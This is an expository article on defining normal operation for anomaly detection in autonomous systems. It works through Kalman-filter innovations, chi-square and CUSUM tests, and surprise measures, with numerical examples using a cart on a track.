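# Probabilistic definitions of normal operation for anomaly detection in autonomous systems

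## What does it mean to say that an autonomous system is operating normally?

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from some account of what is normal. In an autonomous system, such as a robot, driverless car or spacecraft, a monitor compares sensor readings with that account while the system runs and raises an alarm when they disagree. The monitor's value therefore depends on what "normal" means. Some monitors use a probability model of how the system moves and what readings its sensors should produce as it moves. They treat operation as normal as long as the model can predict the readings.

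Probabilistic definitions of normal operation combine old ideas. Statisticians were already writing formal definitions of "discordant observations" in the nineteenth century (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*). The Kalman filter, the best-known method for tracking a moving system through noisy measurements, dates from a 1960 article by Rudolph Kalman.

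### A cart on a track

Suppose a cart runs along a straight track of ten cells, each a metre long. A motor moves it, and a sensor reports which cell it is in. The sensor is noisy and sometimes reports an adjacent cell. The cart's true position is its hidden state, which determines what the cart can do next but which nobody can observe directly. Likewise, NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for spacecraft engineers, says that no monitor observes the true state of a system, only measurements of it, each with some error.

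The cart's model of normal consists of two probability distributions. The dynamic model gives the probability of each next position, given the current position and the motor command. Suppose a command to go forward one cell succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the wheels slip and the cart stays put. The observation model gives the probability of each sensor reading, given the true position. Suppose the sensor reports the correct cell with probability 0.8 and each of the two neighbouring cells with probability 0.1.

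*Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023), a textbook on estimating hidden states, sets two conditions on models of this kind. The next state may depend on the present state but not on anything earlier, and a reading may depend only on the state at that moment. (The book's basic version has no motor command, but adding one changes little.) These conditions are less strict than they look, because the designer chooses what the state includes. If the cart can coast, its position alone does not determine where it will be a second later, but position and speed together very nearly do, so the designer includes speed in the hidden state even though no sensor reports it.

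Tracking the cart is a matter of repeating two steps. Write xₜ for the position at time t, yₜ for the reading, aₜ₋₁ for the last command, and "past" for all earlier readings and all commands so far. The prediction step carries the old estimate forward through the dynamic model:

p(xₜ | past) = Σ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · p(xₜ₋₁ | past)

The sum runs over every position the cart might have been in (for a continuous position it becomes an integral). If the cart was certainly in cell 3 and the command was "forward one", the prediction is cell 4 with probability 0.9 and cell 3 with probability 0.1. Then the reading arrives, and the update step corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule:

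p(xₜ | yₜ, past) = p(yₜ | xₜ) · p(xₜ | past) / p(yₜ | past)

Suppose the sensor reads 4. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for cell 4 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for cell 3. The denominator is their sum, 0.73, so the probability that the cart is in cell 4 rises to about 99%. If the sensor had read 3, the two products would have been 0.09 and 0.08, giving probabilities of about 53% for cell 4 and 47% for cell 3. Each cycle starts from the latest estimate rather than the whole history, so the computation per step stays constant however long the cart runs.

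In ordinary tracking, the denominator in Bayes' rule just makes the probabilities add up to one. It matters more to a monitor, because it is the probability that the model assigned to this reading before it arrived. The probabilities for all possible readings form the predictive distribution: 0.73 for a reading of 4, 0.17 for 3, 0.09 for 5 and 0.01 for 2. A reading of 9 has probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. A working model would assign such readings a small probability, since real sensors do sometimes produce nonsense, but a 9 would still count as extremely abnormal.

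### Four definitions of normal

Most monitors have used definitions of normal operation that don't involve prediction. The simplest requires only that every reading stay between an upper and a lower limit. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) describes this as the most widespread automatic check in space operations. When a measurement crosses a limit, an alarm goes off and engineers inspect the parameter to decide whether anything is wrong. On the cart, limits of 1 and 10 catch a reading of 14, which is off the end of the track, but miss a jump from 3 to 9 in a single step. They also miss contradictions between sensors. If the cart had two position sensors and one read 2 while the other read 8, both readings would be within limits even though the cart cannot be in both places.

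Engineers can address this gap with cross-checks. NASA gives the example of voltage, current and resistance, which are related and so can be checked against one another. But the number of rules grows, and *Self-Awareness In Intelligent Vehicles* (Kanapram, Marin-Plaza and colleagues, 2020) describes the hand-written version for cars as huge nested conditions that are very difficult to track. Standard checks also miss some atypical behaviour in satellites, which is why the French space agency CNES has added machine learning to its older methods, according to *Improving AI Monitoring of Early Life Satellites Using Transfer Learning*.

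Under another definition, a system operates normally when it meets its design specification. If the cart must stop within 10 centimetres of a loading point and stops 40 centimetres short, it is not operating normally, even if it has stopped short every day for a year. But a system can meet its specification and still be faulty. *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling* (Leveson and Katz, 2004) describes an accelerated life test on a batch of programmable chips, in which one chip drew a leakage current of just under 2.5 milliamperes, against a specified maximum of 25 for the total. The chips all came from one silicon wafer and their currents were very close together, but this chip's current was the exception, and a failure analysis found a fault in it. The specification can also be wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie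 and colleagues, 2004) says that a service can fail either because the system departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

If "normal" means statistically common, the odd chip clearly counts as an anomaly. Ruff and colleagues give this definition its usual mathematical form, in which an observation x is anomalous if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of observations under normal behaviour and τ is a chosen threshold. The result depends heavily on what counts as an observation. If a day of the cart's readings is shuffled, each reading is as common as before, so a monitor that scores readings one at a time raises no alarm, even though no cart could have moved that way. Ruff and colleagues note that, in general, every member of a sequence can be normal while the sequence as a whole is not.

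A model of the dynamics can detect the shuffled day because it scores each reading against the ones just before it. *Generative Models for Novelty Detection* (2019) describes normal conditions as those in which "the task follows the rules learned in previous experiences". This definition is still statistical, but p(yₜ | past) replaces the single p⁺ used for all times and situations. The jump from 3 to 9 now counts as abnormal, and so do the two sensors' readings of 2 and 8, since no position of the cart makes both probable. Some researchers who build such models for vehicles call the result "self-awareness". In *Learning Self-Awareness for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues (2020) describe self-awareness as an agent's understanding of its own capacities and limitations, and they build it from learned models of the vehicle's position and camera images.

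A typical mistake of definitions based on prediction is to mark correct behavior as abnormal because it is unfamiliar. This happened in an experiment by Kanapram and colleagues. Two small research vehicles drove in convoy around a square building for four laps, and the researchers learned models of normal operation from those laps. They then repeated the drive with a pedestrian who crossed in front of the leading vehicle. The leader braked, waited and drove on, and the follower stopped behind it. Both vehicles did what they were supposed to do, but the models that tracked motor power together with speed or steering angle marked the behavior as abnormal because nothing like it had occurred in the four laps.

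### Anomaly, fault, failure and novelty

An anomaly is an observation or sequence that does not fit the model of normal, whether or not it is harmful. A fault is a defect in a component, such as a biased sensor or a weakened motor. A failure occurs when the system does not do what it is required to do. The pedestrian stop was an anomaly, but neither a fault nor a failure. If an operator sends the cart around a crate by way of a siding that no earlier run used, the readings will also be anomalous, even though the detour is harmless.

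NASA separates two of these terms with a pair of adjectives. An anomaly is the "unexpected performance of an intended function", and a failure is the "unacceptable" performance of one. Either can occur alone. A spacecraft's cryogenic cooler runs out of coolant at about the time everyone expected, which is a failure without an anomaly. An odd pattern in the power supply that costs the spacecraft nothing is an anomaly without a failure. Faults can also stay out of sight. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, meaning a wrong state somewhere in the system, and many errors never become failures. The cart can show most of the combinations:

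| What happens to the cart | Anomaly | Fault | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes an unfamiliar siding and arrives on time | yes | no | no |
| Its emergency brake is broken, but nothing has called for the brake yet | no | yes | no |
| Its battery runs flat mid-route, exactly when the model predicted | no | no | yes |
| Its position sensor sticks and it hits the end of the track | yes | yes | yes |

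Sources define "fault" differently, which matters when comparing them. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation from an acceptable, usual or standard condition, and reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* treats a fault as a cause, while a NASA software engineering handbook treats it as an undesired system state, a definition broad enough to include failures.

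Novelty is the hardest of the four to define, because it depends on where an observation comes from and not on how it looks. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, cats are normal and a dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense, since a different process produced it. A rare breed of cat is an outlier, improbable but still a cat. A new breed is a novelty, because what counts as a cat has changed and the model needs updating. All three lie in regions of low probability and the same methods detect them, so Ruff and colleagues call them all "anomalies". The European Space Agency's *Novelty Detection* reports that the agency's developers aimed to identify anomalies automatically but could so far detect only new behaviour. The new behaviour usually pointed to an anomaly, but sometimes it was a new way of operating normally.

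The opposite error, treating behaviour as normal because it is familiar, is more dangerous. Foam broke off the Space Shuttle's external tank on many flights, and over the years this became familiar. In 2003 a piece of foam punched a hole in the leading edge of Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up on its return. Leveson and Katz partly blame the way some organisations defined "in-family" behaviour, which included anything someone had accepted or waived, whether or not it met the requirements. A model of normal behaviour learned from earlier flights would have had the same flaw, since foam loss was predictable by then. Leveson and Katz proposed that in-family behaviour must meet the requirements, lie within specification limits and resemble past behaviour, and that repeated events must also share the same underlying mechanism. That definition seems right for autonomous systems too. A predictive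 monitor can compare current behaviour with past behaviour, but someone still has to check that the past behaviour was acceptable.

### What the predictive definition assumes

When an engineer reads "the model predicted this" as "the system is operating normally", four assumptions are at work.

The recordings used as reference data must represent normal operation. Four laps without a pedestrian do not represent driving near people. The ESA detector needed little more than a sensible length of time, such as one orbit, and examples of nominal periods. This is convenient, but it lets whoever picks the examples define what is normal. If the cart already had a slipping wheel during the recordings, slipping counts as normal.

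The class of models must also include one close to the true law of normal behaviour. Ruff and colleagues note that this law is known in only a few settings, such as when certain laws of physics apply. Elsewhere, a learning algorithm picks the best model from a class that a designer has chosen, and even that model may be poor. Suppose the designer models the cart's position as drifting at random from step to step and leaves out speed. To cover ordinary coasting, the learned model must allow large random movements, so it will also accept movements that no healthy cart makes. Other modelling errors may cause false alarms.

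Sensor data must contain information about whatever might go wrong. A cart with a broken emergency brake produces the same position readings as a sound one until it needs the brake. In Kanapram and colleagues' convoy experiment, motor power paired with speed clearly showed the stop for a pedestrian. Steering angle paired with speed did not, and neither did the vehicles' estimated positions, because a car that has stopped on its usual route is still on that route.

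Finally, the alarm threshold needs a justification. If healthy readings follow a standard Gaussian, about 95% of them fall between −1.96 and 1.96, so a monitor with those limits will flag about one healthy reading in twenty. At one reading per second, that makes about 180 false alarms an hour. Kanapram and colleagues measured the mismatch between prediction and evidence on a scale from 0 to 1. They found an average of 0.2 in normal driving and set the alarm at 0.4, but did not report how often normal driving would exceed that threshold. In the model built on vehicle position, the mismatch rose only to 0.2 when the vehicle left its usual path, so an alarm at 0.4 would have missed the departure.

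## How does a sensor reading count for or against a model of hidden state?

A reading counts against a model of normal operation when it lies further from the prediction than the model's uncertainty can explain. The Kalman filter computes both the distance and the uncertainty. It repeats the cycle of prediction and update that tracked the cart from cell to cell, but it treats position as continuous and describes each belief with a Gaussian distribution, so it stores only a mean and a variance. The filter needs so little computing power that it ran on the Apollo spacecraft's navigation computer.

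### One step of the Kalman filter

Put the cart on a 20-metre track and measure its position in metres from the start. The model of normal now consists of two equations, one for the motion and one for the sensor:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

As before, xₜ is the true position and yₜ is the reading, but aₜ₋₁ is now the distance the last command should move the cart. The movement error wₜ and the sensor error vₜ are Gaussian with mean zero and variances q and r, respectively.

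The filter starts from its previous estimate, which has mean m and variance P. Suppose m is 10.0 m and P is 0.025 (in square metres, a standard deviation of about 16 cm). The command is to move 1.0 m, with q = 0.025, and the sensor has r = 0.05. The prediction, marked with a superscript minus, is then:

m⁻ = m + a = 11.0

P⁻ = P + q = 0.05

The variances add because the new movement error is independent of the error in the old estimate. The predicted reading is also 11.0 m, but it is less certain than the predicted position because the sensor adds its own error. The variance of the predicted reading is S = P⁻ + r = 0.10.

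Then the reading arrives, and the filter computes the innovation, ν = y − m⁻, which is the part of the reading that the past did not predict. (Hendrik Bode and Claude Shannon introduced the term in 1950.) The filter moves its estimate some fraction K of the way towards the reading:

new m = m⁻ + Kν

This fraction is the gain. A gain of 0 would ignore the sensor and a gain of 1 would ignore the prediction. After the update, the remaining error is (1 − K)(xₜ − m⁻) − Kvₜ, and its variance is (1 − K)²P⁻ + K²r. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the gain that makes this variance smallest:

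K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + r) = P⁻ / S = 0.5

new P = (1 − K)P⁻ = 0.025

If the reading is 11.2 m, the innovation is 0.2 m and the new estimate is 11.1 m. If the reading is 12.0 m, the innovation is 1.0 m and the new estimate is 11.5 m. The new variance is 0.025 either way, because the reading does not appear in the formulas for P, S and K. For the same reason, an engineer can calculate the gains in advance, as Willsky (1984) points out in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*. The filter therefore reports the same confidence after a wild reading as after an ordinary one, and a monitor can tell them apart only by the innovation.

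### From innovation to evidence

An innovation of one metre means little until we know how large innovations usually are. Dividing its square by the expected variance gives the normalized innovation squared:

NIS = ν² / S

The reading of 11.2 m has an NIS of 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, and the reading of 12.0 m has an NIS of 1 / 0.10 = 10. If the model is right, ν/√S is a standard Gaussian variable, so its square, the NIS, has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. An NIS of 0.4 or more then has probability 0.53, and an NIS of 10 or more has probability about 0.0016.

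The same innovation counts less against the model when the model's prediction is less certain. Suppose the sensor gives no readings for nine steps and reports again on the tenth. The cart has made ten moves without a correction, so P⁻ has grown to 0.275 and S to 0.325. A one-metre innovation now gives an NIS of only 3.1, and a healthy cart would produce a higher NIS about 8% of the time.

The model's predictive density for a reading is exp(−NIS/2) / √(2πS), where only NIS depends on the reading. It is about 1.03 at 11.2 m and 0.0085 at 12.0 m, so under the model a reading near 11.2 m was about 120 times as likely as one near 12.0 m.

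A healthy cart has a 0.16% chance of producing an NIS of 10 or more. The probability that a cart with an NIS of 10 is healthy also depends on how common faults are and what readings they produce. Suppose the sensor breaks in one step out of 10,000, and a broken sensor reports any position on the track with equal density, 0.05 per metre. The reading of 12.0 m is about six times as likely from a broken sensor as from a working one. But the odds started at about 10,000 to 1 in favour of a working sensor, so they are still about 1,700 to 1. A reading of 11.2 m shifts the odds towards a working sensor by a factor of about 20. A reading of 13.0 m, with an NIS of 40, leaves a broken sensor about 1,900 times more likely than a working one. This last result depends on healthy errors being Gaussian that far out, because evidence of a fault grows very quickly with distance under a Gaussian model.

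### Several states and several sensors

Most systems have more than one hidden quantity and more than one sensor. The steps stay the same, with matrices in place of single numbers:

| Quantity | Cart on a track | Matrix form |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | m⁻ = m + a | m⁻ = Fm + Ba |
| Variance of the prediction | P⁻ = P + q | P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q |
| Innovation | ν = y − m⁻ | ν = y − Hm⁻ |
| Innovation variance | S = P⁻ + r | S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R |
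| Gain | K = P⁻ / S | K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹ |
| Updated state | m⁻ + Kν | m⁻ + Kν |
| Updated variance | (1 − K)P⁻ | (I − KH)P⁻ |
| NIS | ν² / S | νᵀS⁻¹ν |

F describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B describes how the command changes the state, and H describes how the state determines the readings. P, Q, R and S are now covariance matrices. Their diagonal entries are variances, and their other entries measure how two errors tend to vary together. The superscript T means the transpose, S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, and I is the identity matrix. If the model is correct and there are d sensor values, NIS follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom and mean d.

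The off-diagonal terms let the filter estimate quantities that no sensor measures. If the state includes speed, an error in the speed estimate causes an error in the predicted position. A cart found further along than expected was therefore probably moving faster than expected, so the filter corrects both its position and speed estimates.

NIS can also detect disagreement between sensors, because it accounts for the covariance between their innovations. If the cart has two position sensors, each with variance 0.05, then each innovation has variance 0.10. The two innovations have a covariance of 0.05, because any error in the predicted position affects both. If both sensors read 0.5 m above the prediction, NIS is 3.3, which a healthy cart would exceed about 19% of the time. If one reads 0.5 m above and the other 0.5 m below, NIS is 10, which a healthy cart would exceed about 0.7% of the time.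 The second case is less likely because a cart half a metre ahead of its prediction would explain two high readings, but not one high and one low. Checking each sensor separately would miss this difference, since each has an NIS of 2.5 in both cases.

### Three properties of healthy innovations

If the model is right, its innovations have mean zero, the predicted variance, and no correlation from one step to the next. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) lists the conditions for the model to be right: the motion and sensor equations must be correct, the errors must be Gaussian with mean zero and independent of one another and over time, and the filter must use their true variances.

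The innovation is the sum of two independent errors, (xₜ − m⁻) + vₜ, each with mean zero, so its mean is zero and its variance is the sum of theirs, S. Innovations at different times are uncorrelated because a correct filter already makes the best prediction that past readings allow. If high innovations tended to follow high innovations, the filter could improve its predictions by aiming higher after each one. For the cart, the covariance between one innovation and the next is P⁻ − KS, which is zero exactly when K = P⁻/S. Engineers call a sequence without such correlations "white", by analogy with white light, because it has equal power at every frequency.

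These properties can fail separately, so each needs its own test.

Suppose the wheels start slipping and the cart covers 0.9 m for every metre commanded. The filter keeps predicting too far ahead and corrects only half of the difference each time, so the innovations settle around an average of −0.2 m. The average of 100 healthy innovations should fall within about 0.06 m of zero, so a test of the mean easily detects the slip. If the sensor's noise variance triples instead, the mean stays at zero, but the variance of the innovations rises from 0.10 to about 0.23. *Innovation approach to detect the faults in multidimensional dynamic systems* covers sensor faults that affect the mean or the variance of the innovations, using a model of an aircraft's pitching and forward motion.

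A test for correlation can find errors that both of these checks miss. Suppose the cart's movements are more erratic than the model assumes (a variance of 0.055 instead of 0.025), but its sensor is less noisy (0.02 instead of 0.05). The innovations still have mean zero and variance 0.10, as predicted. But the filter gives its own predictions too much weight, so successive innovations have a correlation of 0.3. In a healthy run of 100 steps, the measured correlation should stay within about 0.2 of zero, so the test would usually detect this error.

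*Optimal state estimation for cavity optomechanical systems* (2015) applied such tests to a real mechanical device, using a Kalman filter to track it through the light in an optical cavity. The tests covered the mean of the innovations, the shape of their distribution and their power at each frequency. The mean was close to zero, but two features missing from the model fell outside the 95% confidence region. In simulations where the model matched the system perfectly, the innovations agreed closely with the theory.

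The use of innovations to find faults dates from the early 1970s. Willsky credits Mehra and Peschon's 1971 article, *An Innovations Approach to Fault Detection in Dynamic Systems*, with proposing a range of statistical tests on innovations, including chi-square and whiteness tests. The filter models only normal operation, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible faults in advance. By 1975, when *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* appeared, these tests were an established family of methods, alongside filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures and models that included sudden jumps.

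A monitor can also calculate innovations while the system runs. The normalized estimation error squared, which checks the state estimate itself, compares the estimate with the true state. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that this restricts it to simulations and to tests with an external reference. NIS needs only the readings, but normal innovations don't guarantee a correct estimate. If the cart's only position sensor develops a constant offset, the filter's estimate soon shifts to match and the innovations return to normal.

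### Adding up weak evidence

A single-step test would be a poor way to detect the slipping wheels. If the monitor raises an alarm when NIS exceeds 10, a healthy cart triggers it about once in 640 steps, or every 11 minutes at one reading per second. A slipping cart triggers it about once in 170 steps. The typical innovation of −0.2 m under slip is smaller than the ordinary scatter of 0.32 m, so most individual readings look normal, and the evidence of slip comes from many readings taken together.

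The simplest remedy is a sum of NIS values over a sliding window:

1. Choose a window length N. For a correct model, the sum of N values follows a chi-square distribution with N × d degrees of freedom, which gives an upper and a lower limit.
2. After each reading, add the new NIS to the total and subtract the one from N steps earlier.
3. Raise an alarm if the total lies outside the limits.

Over a window of 20 steps, a healthy cart's total NIS should average 20, with a 1% chance of exceeding 37.6 and a 1% chance of falling below 8.3. Twenty innovations of half a metre would each have an NIS of 2.5. A healthy cart exceeds 2.5 on 11% of steps, so none of them would be unusual alone. But they add up to 50, and a healthy cart has only about a 1 in 4,500 chance of a total of 50 or more. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) uses a windowed average of this kind for a filter's self-assessment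 while it runs.

The lower limit can reveal problems that a test for large innovations cannot. According to *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), an average NIS that is too low indicates an underconfident filter, whose stated variances are larger than the real errors, and one that is too high indicates an overconfident filter. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) points out that biased estimates can also raise the average. A low total can also indicate a fault, such as a software error that feeds the filter's own predictions back to it as readings. Every innovation would then be zero, so a test for large innovations would not detect the error.

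Many filters discard readings with a very high NIS before updating, a precaution known as gating. This stops one absurd reading from spoiling the estimate, but, as Or proves, it also means that the average NIS of the accepted readings is always below d, even when the model is exactly right. If the cart's filter rejected the most extreme 5% of healthy readings, the average would fall from 1 to about 0.76. An engineer who didn't allow for this might conclude that the sensor was better than expected and reduce r, and the filter would then reject even more good readings. In Or's tracking simulation, automatic tuning on the accepted readings settled on a biased estimate of the sensor noise, while a corrected version stayed close to the true value. For a monitor, it is safest to calculate NIS before gating, since the rejected readings are the ones most likely to signal a fault.

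Squaring has its own drawback because it discards the innovation's sign. The slipping cart's innovations are mostly negative, which is the clearest evidence that something is wrong, but −0.2 and +0.2 add the same amount to the windowed sum. The slip raises the average NIS only from 1 to 1.4, and the 20-step total exceeds 37.6 in only about 13% of windows.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the sign. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control in factories. To look for a downward shift of size δ in the innovations:

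1. Set a running total g to zero and choose a threshold h.
2. After each reading, replace g with max(0, g − ν − δ/2).
3. Raise an alarm when g reaches h.

For the slipping cart, δ is 0.2 m, so each step subtracts 0.1 m from the total. Innovations of −0.3, +0.1 and −0.5 m would take the total to 0.2, then 0, then 0.4 m. While the cart is healthy, the total drifts down by an average of 0.1 m per step and keeps returning to zero. Once the wheels slip, it climbs by an average of 0.1 m per step. A second total, with the sign of ν reversed, detects upward shifts. With a threshold of 2.5 m on both totals, false alarms occur about once every 760 steps, slightly less often than with the single-step test. The slip triggers an alarm after about 25 steps on average, compared with 170 for the single-step test.

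The rule follows from comparing two models, one for before the change and one for after it. *Detection of Abrupt Changes* (Basseville and Nikiforov, 1993) derives it from the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is after the change than before it. For the cart this ratio is 2(−ν − 0.1), twice the amount that each step adds to g. When g reaches 2.5 m, the readings since it last left zero are therefore about e⁵, or 150, times as probable with slipping wheels as without. Resetting g at zero prevents a long healthy history from building up a large negative total, which would delay detection of a new fault. The last time g was at zero also gives an estimate of when the fault began.

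Unlike the windowed sum, CUSUM needs no fixed window, but it does need a value for δ and is optimal only for a shift of that size. Basseville and Nikiforov suggest choosing the smallest shift worth detecting, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. CUSUM can also detect an increase in sensor noise if it sums NIS minus a constant instead of the signed innovations. But each version is designed to detect one kind of change, while the windowed sum responds to anything that makes the innovations too large or too small overall.

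Willsky describes a more elaborate method, the generalized likelihood ratio test, which uses the pattern that each fault leaves in the innovations. When the cart begins to slip by 0.1 m per step, the average innovation goes from −0.1 to −0.15 to −0.175 m and levels off at −0.2 m. When its sensor suddenly reads 0.4 m too high, the average innovation goes from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 m and fades away. The monitor calculates these patterns in advance and compares the innovations with each one, for every possible starting time in a recent window. A good match suggests which fault occurred, when it began and how large it is. The method needs more computation and, unlike a simple test for whiteness, a list of faults to look for. Willsky adds that designers often require the evidence to stay above the threshold for some time, which reduces false alarms from brief disturbances that the model omits.

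### When the system is not linear

All of this assumes that the state and the readings follow linear equations, so that a Gaussian belief stays Gaussian. Most vehicles move nonlinearly when they turn. The extended Kalman filter, which engineers developed in the 1960s largely at NASA's Ames Research Center, handles this by replacing each nonlinear equation with its tangent at the current estimate. It still passes the mean through the nonlinear equations, but uses the tangents' slopes in place of F and H to calculate variances and gains.

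Suppose a sensor on the cart measures the distance to a beacon 3 m to the side of the track. When the cart is x metres past the point opposite the beacon, the reading should be √(x² + 9) metres. At x = 4 the distance is 5 m and the slope is 0.8, so an extra 10 cm of travel adds about 8 cm to the reading. The tangent is a good approximation there as long as the filter's position estimate is accurate to within a few tens of centimetres.

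When the cart's estimated position is directly opposite the beacon, the filter predicts a reading of 3 m. Because the slope there is zero, it calculates that a small error in position would not affect the reading. But an error in either direction makes the true distance longer. If the position is uncertain by about a metre (a variance of 1 m²), the readings will average about 3.15 m. The innovations then have a mean of about 15 cm and a larger variance than the filter expects, even though the cart and beacon are working properly and the equations are correct. A monitor that used the chi-square limits would therefore raise too many alarms.

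With an extended Kalman filter, NIS only approximately follows a chi-square distribution, and the approximation gets worse as the equations curve more sharply over the range of the filter's uncertainty. Willsky found that the Gaussian formula still worked well for deciding which of several models fitted best in several applications with clearly non-Gaussian noise. He also warned that linearization errors act like extra noise and make models harder to distinguish. Choosing between models is less demanding than holding to a stated false-alarm rate, because an error that affects every model equally does not change their ranking.

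Engineers still use NIS to check these filters. *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design* (2025), on agricultural biogas plants, scores each candidate tuning partly on its errors in predicting the measurements and partly on the mean, variance and confidence interval of its NIS. Where the tangent is too inaccurate, the unscented Kalman filter is a common alternative. It passes a small set of chosen points through the full nonlinear equations and fits a Gaussian to the results. For the cart opposite the beacon, those points would include positions on both sides, so the predicted reading would correctly be above 3 m.

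## How large a mismatch should count as abnormal?

For a Kalman filter with Gaussian errors, NIS measures the mismatch and the threshold comes from the chi-square distribution. Many monitors have no such distribution, so they need a more general measure and another way to set the threshold. Several such measures come from neuroscience, where researchers call them measures of surprise and compare them with people's behaviour and brain activity. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 measures of surprise.

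### Four measures of mismatch

Shannon surprise, −ln p(yₜ | past), measures how improbable a reading was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the reading in advance. On the ten-cell track, the expected reading of 4 had probability 0.73, which gives a surprise of 0.31. A reading of 2, with probability 0.01, has a surprise of 4.6. For continuous readings, a probability density replaces the probability, so the result depends on the units. If the filter predicted 11.0 m and the reading is 12.0 m, the surprise is 4.8 when the density is per metre and 9.4 when it is per centimetre.

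Bayesian surprise measures how far a reading moved the system's beliefs. Its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the beliefs before and after the reading:

D(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] dx

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. Its value also depends on which belief comes first, and researchers order them differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, put the new belief first, which gives 2.6 for the reading of 12.0 m. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the old belief first, which gives 5.2.

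*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) introduced Bayes factor surprise, which is the probability of the reading if the situation has just changed abruptly, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. Suppose someone may have lifted the cart and put it down anywhere on its 20-metre track. If the cart was moved, every reading has a density of about 0.05 per metre. A reading of 12.0 m has a density of 0.0085 per metre if the cart was not moved, so its Bayes factor surprise is 0.05 / 0.0085, or about 5.9.

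The Hellinger distance compares the predicted hidden state with the state that the sensor evidence suggests. If p and q are those two distributions, the distance is:

H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx)

The Hellinger distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Kanapram and colleagues chose it for their convoy experiment partly because, unlike the KL divergence, it does not depend on the order in which the distributions are compared. For the cart, both distributions are Gaussian with variance 0.05 and their means differ by the innovation ν, so H = √(1 − exp(−ν²/0.4)).

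| Measure | What it compares | Reading of 11.2 m | Reading of 12.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise (per metre) | the reading with the prediction | −0.03 | 4.8 |
| Bayesian surprise (new belief first) | beliefs before and after the reading | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Bayes factor surprise | "changed" with "not changed" | 0.05 | 5.9 |
| Hellinger distance | predicted state with sensor evidence | 0.31 | 0.96 |

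All four rise with the size of the innovation, so in this example they rank readings in the same order as NIS. They can disagree when the filter's uncertainty varies. If the sensor gives no readings for nine steps, the next reading greatly narrows the estimate of the cart's position. This gives it a Bayesian surprise of 0.51 even if it is exactly as predicted and nothing about it is abnormal. In ordinary running, an innovation of 41 cm would give the same surprise.

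Shannon and Bayes factor surprise rank readings differently when some changes are more likely than others. Suppose that people who move the cart nearly always leave it at a loading point at 15 m. With a prediction of 11 m, readings of 7 m and 15 m are equally improbable for an undisturbed cart, so they have the same Shannon surprise. But 15 m is much better evidence of a move, so its Bayes factor surprise is higher. If the predictive distribution allows for moves, Shannon surprise is lower at 15 m than at 7 m, because 15 m is the more probable reading overall.

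With any of these measures, one reading is not enough to distinguish a cart that has moved from a sensor that has briefly failed. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that waits for a second reading. After a large error, the method prepares to increase the uncertainty of both the estimate and the sensor by the same factor, and the next reading determines whether it does so. In simulations with both lasting changes and brief outliers, no tested setting of an adaptive Kalman filter did better than this method on both. A model with inside information about the simulation tracked the changes better but was less stable after outliers.

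### Surprise and learning

Wang and colleagues object that Shannon surprise confuses rarity with new knowledge. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 small areas on a board. Every throw has a Shannon surprise of 6.9, but someone who already knows these probabilities learns nothing about the board from any throw. One remedy is to subtract the surprise of the most probable outcome, which leaves zero for every throw. Wang and colleagues reply that finding the most probable outcome would take an omniscient oracle. That requirement seems too strict for a monitor, which only needs the most probable reading under its own model. In a Kalman filter, this is the predicted reading, and the subtraction leaves half the NIS. A threshold set from past throws would also solve the problem, because no throw could exceed it.

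They object to Bayesian surprise because it fades as data accumulate. Suppose the cart is parked and the filter treats its position as fixed. After one reading, a second that is 1 m away from the estimate has a Bayesian surprise of 2.6. After 1,000 readings, the same discrepancy moves the estimate by only a millimetre and has a Bayesian surprise of 0.01, even though a healthy sensor would produce such a reading only about once in 130,000 steps. The problem doesn't arise when the cart is moving, because each movement adds uncertainty about its position, but it does arise for a monitor that learns a fixed quantity, such as the diameter of a wheel.

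*Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) addresses the problem by using "confidence-corrected" surprise, which compares the current belief with what a beginner with no initial preference among the possibilities would conclude from the new reading alone. An odd reading can therefore stand out even after long experience. As Wang and colleagues point out, however, the result depends on how the designer describes the beginner's beliefs, and Bayes factor surprise has the same weakness.

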